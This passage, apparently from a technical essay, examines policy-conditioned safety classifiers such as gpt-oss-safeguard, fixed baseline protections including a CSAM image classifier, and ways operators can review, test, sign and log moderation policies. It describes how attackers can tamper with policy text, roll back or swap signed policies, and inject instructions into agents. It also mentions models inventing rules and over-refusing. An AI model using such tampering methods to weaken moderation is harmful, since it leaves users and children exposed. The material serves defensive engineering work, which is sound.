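Each safeguard model scored lower than its base model in nine of the eleven categories, and the largest drops were almost nine points, although OpenAI describes the safeguard models as generally on par with the base models, with minor declines in some categories.

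Even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence of a baseline for classification, because a label is harmless text whether or not it is correct. A program that answered "0" to every message would score 1.000, since it would never write hate speech or illicit advice, but it would miss every violation as a classifier. Conversely, a model that will write a threat may be very good at recognising one.

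The chat tests also include no operator's policy for the model to follow or resist. OpenAI ran them because the weights are public and someone might use the models as chatbots anyway. The tests are a reasonable check on that risk.

A model that declines a harmful request has usually recognised the harm, so the chat test scores may be weak evidence that the safeguard models still have the knowledge a baseline would need. But OpenAI also trained them to apply whatever policy they receive, and the chat tests cannot show what they do when a policy conflicts with that knowledge.

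The models' reasoning is no better as evidence of a baseline judgment, because OpenAI warns that it can stray from the supplied policy. If an operator tried a permissive policy, the model might still write in its reasoning that threats are never acceptable. It could have made up that rule, and it might not write it next time.

### The case for a baseline

A classifier cannot tell whether a policy left something out deliberately or by mistake. The main argument for a baseline is that this hardly matters for a small amount of very harmful content, which no reasonable operator would want to allow. A baseline limited to that content would catch it without having to guess what anyone intended.

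A baseline also helps when an attacker controls the policy. If an attacker exempted one person's threats from the children's site's rules, a site with a separate check for credible threats would still block them. The attacker could misuse the rest of the policy, for instance to get harmless posts removed, because a baseline only adds blocks.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest candidate for a built-in judgment, because an operator's policy cannot make it lawful. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world and that every viewing harms the children again.

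Few other subjects are so clear-cut. For example, Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM wrote two policies on alcohol for a tourism chatbot. The policy for places where adults may drink forbids instructions on how minors can obtain alcohol but allows facts about its effects on developing bodies. The policy for places that prohibit alcohol forbids any information about alcoholic drinks. A baseline that suited both would contain only what both forbid, such as the instructions for minors. It would shrink with each country or product added, so a baseline that every operator could accept would have to be short.

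OpenAI's practice gives some support to fixed checks. In describing its work against child exploitation, OpenAI says it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, a method called hash matching. It also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for new material. Neither method needs a language model to interpret a policy.

### Objections and replies

**A baseline may be a hidden rule.** Baracaldo and colleagues call the protections built into models "typically good first lines of defense", but complain that developers describe them vaguely and that user organisations cannot control them. If a classifier keeps blocking a post that the policy allows, a moderator may waste days rewriting the policy when the baseline is the cause. Child-safety tools have been especially opaque. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell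 and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations routinely give up on these tools because they cannot evaluate how well the tools work.

Developers could answer much of this objection by publishing the rule. For CSAM, they can publish definitions and error rates, though they cannot publish examples. The classifier could also return a separate code when the baseline, rather than the operator's policy, caused a block.

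**A baseline may block legitimate work.** A paediatrician may need to describe a child's injuries, and a researcher may need to label extremist propaganda. Baracaldo and colleagues list over-refusal among the drawbacks of built-in protections. A baseline could even hinder child-safety work. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that investigators use CSAM classifiers to prioritise reports and identify victims. Software that deleted every flagged image would defeat that purpose.

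One reply is to keep detection the same for everyone but let approved organisations decide what to do with a flag. A hospital could send flagged messages to a clinician, and a children's site could block them immediately. This works only if someone controls the approvals carefully, since an attacker who could grant an exemption would have a new way to switch the baseline off.

**Operators should decide.** OpenAI wrote in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard that "the developer always decides what policy to use" and chooses what, if anything, to do with the verdict. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, said in the same announcement that organisations deserve to study, modify and use safety technology freely. ROOST's post on the release adds that closed systems concentrate risk. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* includes a passage, apparently from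 Mistral, arguing that safety tools should run wherever the operator does and follow the operator's policy.

IBM's work gives this objection some practical support. Baracaldo and colleagues asked five specialists to debate 102 draft policies, and a sixth person, who had real authority in the organisation, to approve or reject the results. The approver rejected some because the risks did not seem to need a rule in that setting. Six participants are too few to show how often this happens, but in this case a competent person left out rules on purpose, and a broad baseline would have overruled some of those choices.

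These statements are not a case against every fixed protection, though. Baracaldo and colleagues object to vague, general-purpose rules and do not discuss whether a few judgments should hold under any policy. A tool can also be open to inspection and still have a fixed purpose. ROOST, for example, promotes policies written by operators but also helps distribute OpenAI's CSAM classifier, whose purpose operators do not change.

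**A baseline may create a false sense of safety.** If the children's site lost its rule about blades, a baseline would not help, because no general list of severe harms would include chopping onions. Yet staff who knew a baseline was on might check the policy less often. Publishing what the baseline covers and misses would reduce this danger, but people do not always read documentation. This objection is therefore harder to answer than the one about hidden rules.

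On balance, the case seems strong for building in a short, published list of content that almost every operator must block anyway. The case weakens quickly as the list grows, because each addition is more likely than the last to overrule a choice an operator made for good reasons.

### Where could a baseline go?

A model developer could train the baseline into the weights of the policy-conditioned classifier. Every copy of the model would then include the protection, with no extra step. But the model would have to learn both to follow the supplied policy and to disregard it in certain cases, and only tests under many policies could show whether it had learned when to do each.

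Training data is also a problem. Baracaldo and colleagues mention a public safety dataset with fewer than ten child-safety examples, which is far too few. They also cite research showing that later fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, so a determined operator could probably remove a baseline from it.

Alternatively, a hosting provider could put a short policy in the system message, where it would outrank the operator's policy in the developer message. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard's ranking of messages lets providers and developers each control guardrails at their own level. If the operator's policy allowed threats and the provider's did not, the model should follow the provider's.

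OpenAI has published no score for that conflict, because its tests only set each of these two messages against the user's. The weak results on protecting phrases are a reason to test the arrangement before relying on it. It also doesn't help an operator that runs the model in-house, because that operator writes both messages. A provider's policy is still text in a prompt, so the provider can make the same mistakes as operators when writing and delivering it.

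A third option is to run a separate classifier with a fixed taxonomy beside the policy-conditioned one. It computes g(x), which does not take the policy P as input, so changing the policy text cannot affect its verdict. Neither of the other options has this guarantee by design.

For text, an operator could use the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API, which OpenAI (2026) describes as free up to a rate limit. It takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each harm category. Somebody could still disconnect such a classifier or set its threshold too high, but that would take a separate step from editing the policy.

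| Placement | Who can change it | Effect of a bad operator policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | The model developer, or anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model | Unknown until someone tests it | Conflicts with training to follow the policy |
| Provider's policy | The hosting provider | Small if the model ranks messages reliably | Relies on text in the same prompt |
| Separate fixed classifier | Whoever runs it and sets its threshold | None on its own verdict | Ignores the setting, so it may block legitimate work |

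### Which protections does Google keep fixed?

Google's *Safety settings*, part of the Gemini API documentation, explains that Gemini always blocks core harms, such as content that endangers children, and that developers cannot adjust this. They can adjust other filters. A video game maker, for example, might allow more content that Google rates as dangerous. These adjustable filters are off by default.

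Google's documentation describes the fixed protections slightly differently for different products. For the Firebase app-building platform, *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what they cover. It lists harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as the categories developers can configure. For Google Cloud, *Safety and content filters* lists CSAM and personally identifiable information as the material that non-configurable filters block.

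Personal information is a surprising entry beside CSAM, because many businesses handle names and addresses lawfully, and a human-resources tool may have good reason to repeat them. Its inclusion suggests that a provider's fixed list can reflect the provider's own legal or commercial worries as well as near-universal prohibitions.

The lists partly specify a baseline, and Google's rule that developers cannot switch it off is meant to make it stable. However, the lists describe what Google intends to block and don't measure how much of it Google catches.

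These protections also apply to every prompt, which could cause trouble for an operator that used Gemini itself to judge posts against a custom policy. A post about a cyberattack might trigger the fixed protection before Gemini produced a label. The operator would need to decide in advance whether to count a blocked request, which is much like a refusal, as a violation.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

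On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that only estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The gpt-oss-safeguard models read only text, so no policy could make them do this. OpenAI built the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Through NCMEC, OpenAI got access to restricted data from past cases, which an ordinary developer could not obtain.

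Hash matching can find only images that someone has already identified. OpenAI's new classifier looks for images that no one has identified yet, including AI-generated ones. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that it gives risk scores to help reviewers decide what to examine first. Vetted organisations can use it for free. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free moderation tool, Coop, provides both.

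In OpenAI's evaluation on user-uploaded images, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said its flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the drop in flags, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

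Early users had varied results, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that hosts generative AI models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video-generation software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These two figures are hard to compare because a company may not ban someone even when the flag was right. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

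The CSAM classifier comes closer to meeting the three conditions for a baseline than anything in gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for it, a document on a model's purpose, data and performance, that includes definitions and test results. ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The operator supplies no policy, so no policy error can change the score.

The measurements also show serious gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images that reviewers had tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups listed. According to ROOST, detection is also weaker for the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

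Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that other companies' classifiers have similar biases that nobody has published. An operator who sees only an average detection rate can miss a group of children for whom the baseline works much less well.

The classifier is also only part of a baseline, because it produces a score and the operator still picks the threshold and decides what happens above it. An operator that set the threshold far too high would get almost no protection, even if the classifier worked.

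### What "block if either flags" would cost

Many services already combine a fixed classifier with one that reads a policy, usually to save money. ROOST recommends fast classifiers or hash matching as a first pass, and slower models for harder cases. OpenAI's checks on biology and self-harm follow this pattern.

A two-stage arrangement like that does not provide a baseline. If the second model has the final say, content counts as a violation only when *both* models flag it, so a permissive policy at the second stage can release everything the first stage caught. A baseline needs the opposite rule, which blocks a message if *either* model flags it:

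blocked = flagged by the fixed classifier, or flagged under the operator's policy.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are severe enough for the baseline to cover. The fixed classifier catches 90% of severe messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

- Severe messages caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless messages blocked: 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500

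These figures hold even if the operator's policy allows everything, because the fixed classifier doesn't use that policy. The service would still miss 10 severe messages, and only 90 of its 590 blocks would be correct, a precision of about 15%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare severe messages are. If only 10 in 100,000 were severe, the same classifier would catch 9 and still block about 500 harmless messages, which brings precision below 2%. This is one reason why, as ROOST notes, a classifier's precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. At such rates, a service with enough human reviewers would do better to send them the flagged messages than to block automatically.

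Now suppose the policy-conditioned classifier catches 80 of the 100 severe messages when its policy is correct, and that the two classifiers' errors are independent. Together they would miss 100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 messages and catch 98. In practice both would probably miss some of the same messages, so together they would catch fewer than 98.

| Operator's policy | Caught without the fixed classifier | Caught with it | Extra severe messages caught |
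|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| Allows everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |

OpenAI uses a similar measure in its evaluation of its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0. It counts the harmful images that either the prompt check or the image check catches, and separately counts those that only the prompt check catches. An operator could calculate the same figures for a fixed classifier and a policy-conditioned one, but would need to test bad policies as well as the intended one. In the example, a test with only the correct policy would show the fixed classifier adding 18 catches and up to 500 false blocks. The operator might reasonably switch it off on that basis, and would then lose the other 72 catches, which it makes only when the policy fails.

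## How can an operator protect and test the policy input?

If the policy fails, a separate fixed classifier would still stop some severe content, but it could not enforce the operator's own rules, such as one about blades. To protect those rules, the operator has to control the policy text at every step from the first draft to the finished prompt, mostly with methods from ordinary software engineering.

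### Review before release

The simplest control is to have a second person approve every change. A reviewer might well have stopped the first unapproved change to Grok's prompt. xAI had a review process by the time of the second, but somebody bypassed it, so the software that publishes a policy should refuse any version without a second approval. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on changes. Publishing a moderation policy would also help outsiders spot a bad edit, but it would show people how to stay just inside the rules.

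Baracaldo and colleagues report that review discussions in IBM's trial reduced the 102 draft policies to 80, partly because many overlapped. The team kept each version in a git repository, which records who changed what. But the participants mostly ignored the version field in the policy files, and a second group, of legal experts, copied the files into Word to edit them. Having the repository assign version numbers automatically is safer than relying on policy writers to do it.

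IBM also built a tool that compares policies by topic and reports cases where one allows what another forbids. Baracaldo and colleagues say experts should check its output. A tool like this could miss the conflict between the children's site's rules on blades and cooking, because the two topics seem unrelated even though a post about chopping onions falls under both. Writing test posts that fall under two rules is a better way to find such conflicts.

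Even published example policies can contain gaps. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's user guide defines severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, but requires the model to lower the severity by one level in unclear cases. An unclear post at level 2 would move to level 1, which the policy doesn't define.

### Starting from a template

An operator who starts from a good template is less likely to forget a common harm. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on their scope and difficult cases. The policy on dangerous activities includes pairs of similar examples. For instance, it allows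 a question about where to buy a medicine, but not if the user wants the medicine for a dangerous challenge.

OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and its announcement gives no error rates for them. The policy on dangerous activities mainly covers viral challenges, stunts and risky procedures at home. It would probably allow the question about sharpening a chef's knife, so the children's site would still need its own rule. The policy also refers some cases, such as those involving self-harm, to another policy, which the operator has to supply.

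### When a language model drafts the policy

Some operators may want a language model to write or update their rules. Google's Sapien writes a policy for each task an agent receives, and it keeps untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, away from the model that writes the policy.

Tiffany and colleagues also compared Sapien's policies with a simple list of permitted tools. Of 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of short agent tasks, the list ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%, depending on the model, and Sapien ruled out at least 93.2%. Of 212 attacks from a benchmark with longer tasks, the list ruled out 32.4% and Sapien 64.6%.

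These results show how tightly the policies restrict an agent. They do not measure the benefit of isolation, because the test assumed that no attacker had influenced the initial policy. Tiffany and colleagues did not compare Sapien with a version whose policy writer also read untrusted text.

Isolation also has an exception. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien writes further rules from the list, so anyone who can edit it can influence those rules. The policy writer also makes mistakes without an attacker's influence, and needlessly loose policies accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on the longer tasks. Sapien was also slower, averaging 66 to 144 seconds per AgentDojo task, compared with 12 to 62 for an agent without a policy.

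A moderation team would face a similar risk if it asked a model to revise its policy after reading last week's posts, because part of the model's input would come from the people the policy restricts. The team could avoid this by keeping the posts out of the drafting prompt. If the model needs them as examples, the team should treat the model's draft as untrusted until people have reviewed and tested it.

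### Comparing the old policy with the new one

OpenAI's user guide recommends running a new policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before release to see how it would label content. An operator can turn this into a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work:

1. Collect a fixed set of examples and have people label them under the intended policy. Include violations and near misses for every rule, along with severe content that no version should allow.
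2. Run the current policy at least twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Run the proposed policy with the same model, prompt template, threshold and reasoning effort.
4. List every item that moves from block to pass, and separately every item that moves from pass to block.
5. Require someone other than the author to approve each move from block to pass. If a move is intentional, update the item's label.

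An overall accuracy score can't replace the list. If a new policy corrects four false alarms in a set of 200 items but lets through four threats that the old one blocked, accuracy stays the same, but the four threats appear on the list.

Some verdicts on the list will have changed by chance. At the rates Weng and colleagues found for general-purpose models, between 1 and 14 verdicts in a set of 200 would change without any edit to the policy. Running the affected items several more times under both versions of the policy helps separate real changes from noise.

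The set should also include cases where the operator's rules differ from common ideas of harm. Ponak points out that a model can score well because its built-in judgment happens to match the rules, then fail when the two differ. The chef's knife question is a useful test item for the children's site because most models would classify it as harmless.

Running the policy on several models can also help, as Ponak and colleagues proposed for a workshop in October 2026. Disagreement between the models can be a sign of an ambiguous rule, though it doesn't show which model is right.

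### How many test items are enough?

If an edit changes the verdict on a share p of posts, the chance that it changes none of n independent test items is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a set of 200 items, the probability of missing an edit that affects 5% of posts is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For an edit that affects 1% of posts, it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The table shows how larger sets reduce these probabilities.

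| Share of posts affected | Chance of missing it with 200 items | With 1,000 items | With 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00004 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.00004 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

If none of the 200 verdicts changes, the operator can be 95% confident that the edit changes the verdict on less than about 1.5% of posts. On a service with 100,000 posts a day, that could still be nearly 1,500 changed verdicts a day.

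The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the set consists of 20 posts, each reworded ten times, it may give little more information than 20 items. The probability of missing an edit that affects 5% of posts could then be as high as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

A random test set can easily miss rare violations. If 1 post in 500 is about blades, a random set of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. The operator should deliberately include some items for each rule. With 20 independent posts about blades, the test will almost certainly detect an edit that changes half the verdicts on such posts, but it has a 12% chance of missing one that changes a tenth of them.

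No realistic test set will catch every deliberate change to the policy. For example, an added exemption for threats from one named account wouldn't change any test verdicts unless the set included a threat from that account. A reviewer comparing the old and new versions of the policy would have a much better chance of noticing it.

### Deleting and reordering rules

The regression test can reveal a lost rule only if losing that rule changes some verdicts. To check this, the operator can delete each rule in turn and rerun the items that violate only that rule. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of such cases. If that rate applied independently to each item, a set with three violations of a rule would show no change after its deletion 26% of the time, and a set with ten violations would show no change about 1% of the time.

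If many items stay blocked after the operator deletes a rule, another rule may cover them, or the model may be flagging them because of its training. Either way, deliberately removing that rule from the policy might have little effect. One further run with an empty policy shows what verdicts the model would give if the whole policy disappeared.

Rearranging the rules should not change any verdicts unless the policy gives earlier rules priority. If an item's verdict does change, the item may be hard for the model to classify, or two rules may conflict. The operator could then write down which rule takes priority, or have the model check the item against one rule at a time.

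For a policy with 14 rules, deleting each rule in turn and trying five new rule orders on a full set of 200 items takes 3,800 verdicts. An operator could run all these tests before each release and a smaller selection while drafting.

### Signing the approved text

After approval, few people or programs should be able to change the live policy. Restricting write access prevents most accidental and unauthorised edits, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by someone who has permission or changes by an intruder using that person's account.

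A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different hash. If the hash is stored beside the policy, an attacker who can edit the policy can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this, because producing a valid one requires a secret key. The key should be stored where policy editors cannot reach it.

An operator could protect a classifier's prose policy with the signature checks that *Bundles* describes for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies formal rules, such as who may open a file, for other software. Open Policy Agent can download its rules as a signed package. It verifies the signature with a public key that it received separately, confirms that the package contains exactly the files on the signed list, and compares each file's hash with the one listed. If any check fails, it keeps its existing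 rules and reports an error. But an operator has to turn on signature checking. Otherwise, the program loads unsigned packages without reporting an error.

A valid signature proves where a policy came from, but not that it is sound. Someone can sign a policy with a missing rule, or even an empty file. An attacker may also be able to misuse a correctly signed policy. The Update Framework's *Security*, a guide to protecting software updates, describes several attacks of this kind. The table applies them to the children's site.

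| Problem | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The classifier receives last year's signed policy, which had no rule on blades | Refuse any version older than the newest one already seen |
| Freeze | The classifier keeps receiving the current policy and misses an urgent update | Make each approval expire unless someone renews it |
| Mix-and-match | New rules arrive with old definitions | Sign all the files as one set |
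| Wrong file | The classifier receives the cookery site's signed policy | Tie each signature to one product |
| Stolen key | An intruder signs a new policy | Require signatures from several keys and replace stolen ones quickly |

Open Policy Agent can record when someone signed a package, but it doesn't use the date during verification, so a signature check alone would accept an old package. An operator that wants to restore an earlier policy should release the old text under a new version number so that the defence against rollback accepts it.

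Signing the stored file does not protect the policy after it is loaded. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that puts the policy in the system message and adds a short instruction about the output. The addition is harmless, but the model receives something different from the approved file. The operator should therefore also hash the finished prompt, excluding the content under review, and compare the result with the hash from the tested version.

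The assembly software should keep the policy and the content in separate messages. Santos-Grueiro recommends basing a text's authority on its source and never on its wording, so a post that claims to be a system policy is still treated as content. Separate messages let the software distinguish the policy from the post, but the model may still give the post too much weight.

### Making sure the whole policy fits

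In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro tests a defence that copies every policy that currently applies into the prompt word for word (exact replay). The defence also checks beforehand that the full set fits (a preflight check) and stops if it does not (failing closed).

As described earlier, the preflight check stopped the software in the 25 of 48 trials that would otherwise have failed silently. When the software tried to copy every policy, including irrelevant ones, it stopped in all 48 trials, even though the relevant policies alone would have fitted in 23 of them.

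Santos-Grueiro also proposes a fuller design, ControlCapsule, which records the source of each policy and checks the agent's actions afterwards. It stopped in 27 or 31 of the trials, depending on how it formatted the policies, and had no measured advantage over exact replay with a preflight check. An operator could therefore reasonably start with exact replay and a preflight check, which is the simpler design. Neither design ensures that a model will follow a policy that arrives intact.

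For a classifier, the preflight check is

policy + other instructions + content + room for the answer ≤ the model's limit,

with every length in tokens. If the limit is 2,048 tokens, for example, a 600-token policy leaves fewer than 1,448 for the post. If a post is too long, the software can split it or send it to a person, but it should never shorten the policy. Splitting has a cost of its own, because a threat that makes sense only across two parts could get through. Models that reason before answering also need room for their reasoning.

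### When the policy does not load

An operator has to decide in advance what happens if a check fails. It can stop issuing verdicts and hold new posts for human review, which is safe but delays harmless posts and could overwhelm the reviewers. Or it can use the last approved version of the policy, as Open Policy Agent does. That software can save a copy to disk in case the server that supplies its rules is unavailable at startup. This keeps the service running, but the older version lacks any rules added since, so the operator should limit how long it can stay in use.

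Guardrails is an OpenAI library that adds safety checks to applications. According to its documentation, the default is to treat a check that fails to run as not triggered, so the application continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

Even the strict setting might not catch an empty policy, because a classifier can run normally without any rules and return "safe". The loading software should therefore check for the expected rules, such as those on threats and blades, and reject the file if any are missing.

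The operator can also send a few known violations through the live system every few minutes. The best examples are ones whose verdict changed in the deletion test. A randomly chosen violation might stay blocked even when rules are missing, as many did when LPG-4B lost all its rules.

### Logs and visible reasoning

After Facebook lost part of its guidance, it could not count its wrongful removals. An operator that records the policy version with every decision can find those made under a faulty version and redo them.

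An operator can base these records on the format in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, where each entry can include a unique identifier, the version of the rules, the input, the result and the time. A classifier's log should also record the model version, threshold, reasoning effort and hash of the finished prompt, since a change in any of these could explain a changed verdict.

Logs can be incomplete. Open Policy Agent can remove passwords and other sensitive details before sending an entry, but an investigator cannot fully repeat a decision if part of the input is missing. If a rate limit is set, it also drops entries when too many arrive at once, so records from a sudden surge in posts could be lost. A log that contains the posts needs strict access controls.

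OpenAI's user guide suggests asking gpt-oss-safeguard for the rules it applied and a short rationale. Osprey, ROOST's free rules engine, can log both. The logs can help an auditor find a definition the model misread or a cited rule that is no longer in the policy.

A convincing explanation does not prove that the model followed the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy, and LPG-4B usually identified the right rule but seldom changed its verdict when that rule was rewritten to permit the content. An auditor can check an important verdict by rerunning the case with the cited rule deleted or reversed. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule explains it, the model probably did not base its decision on that rule.
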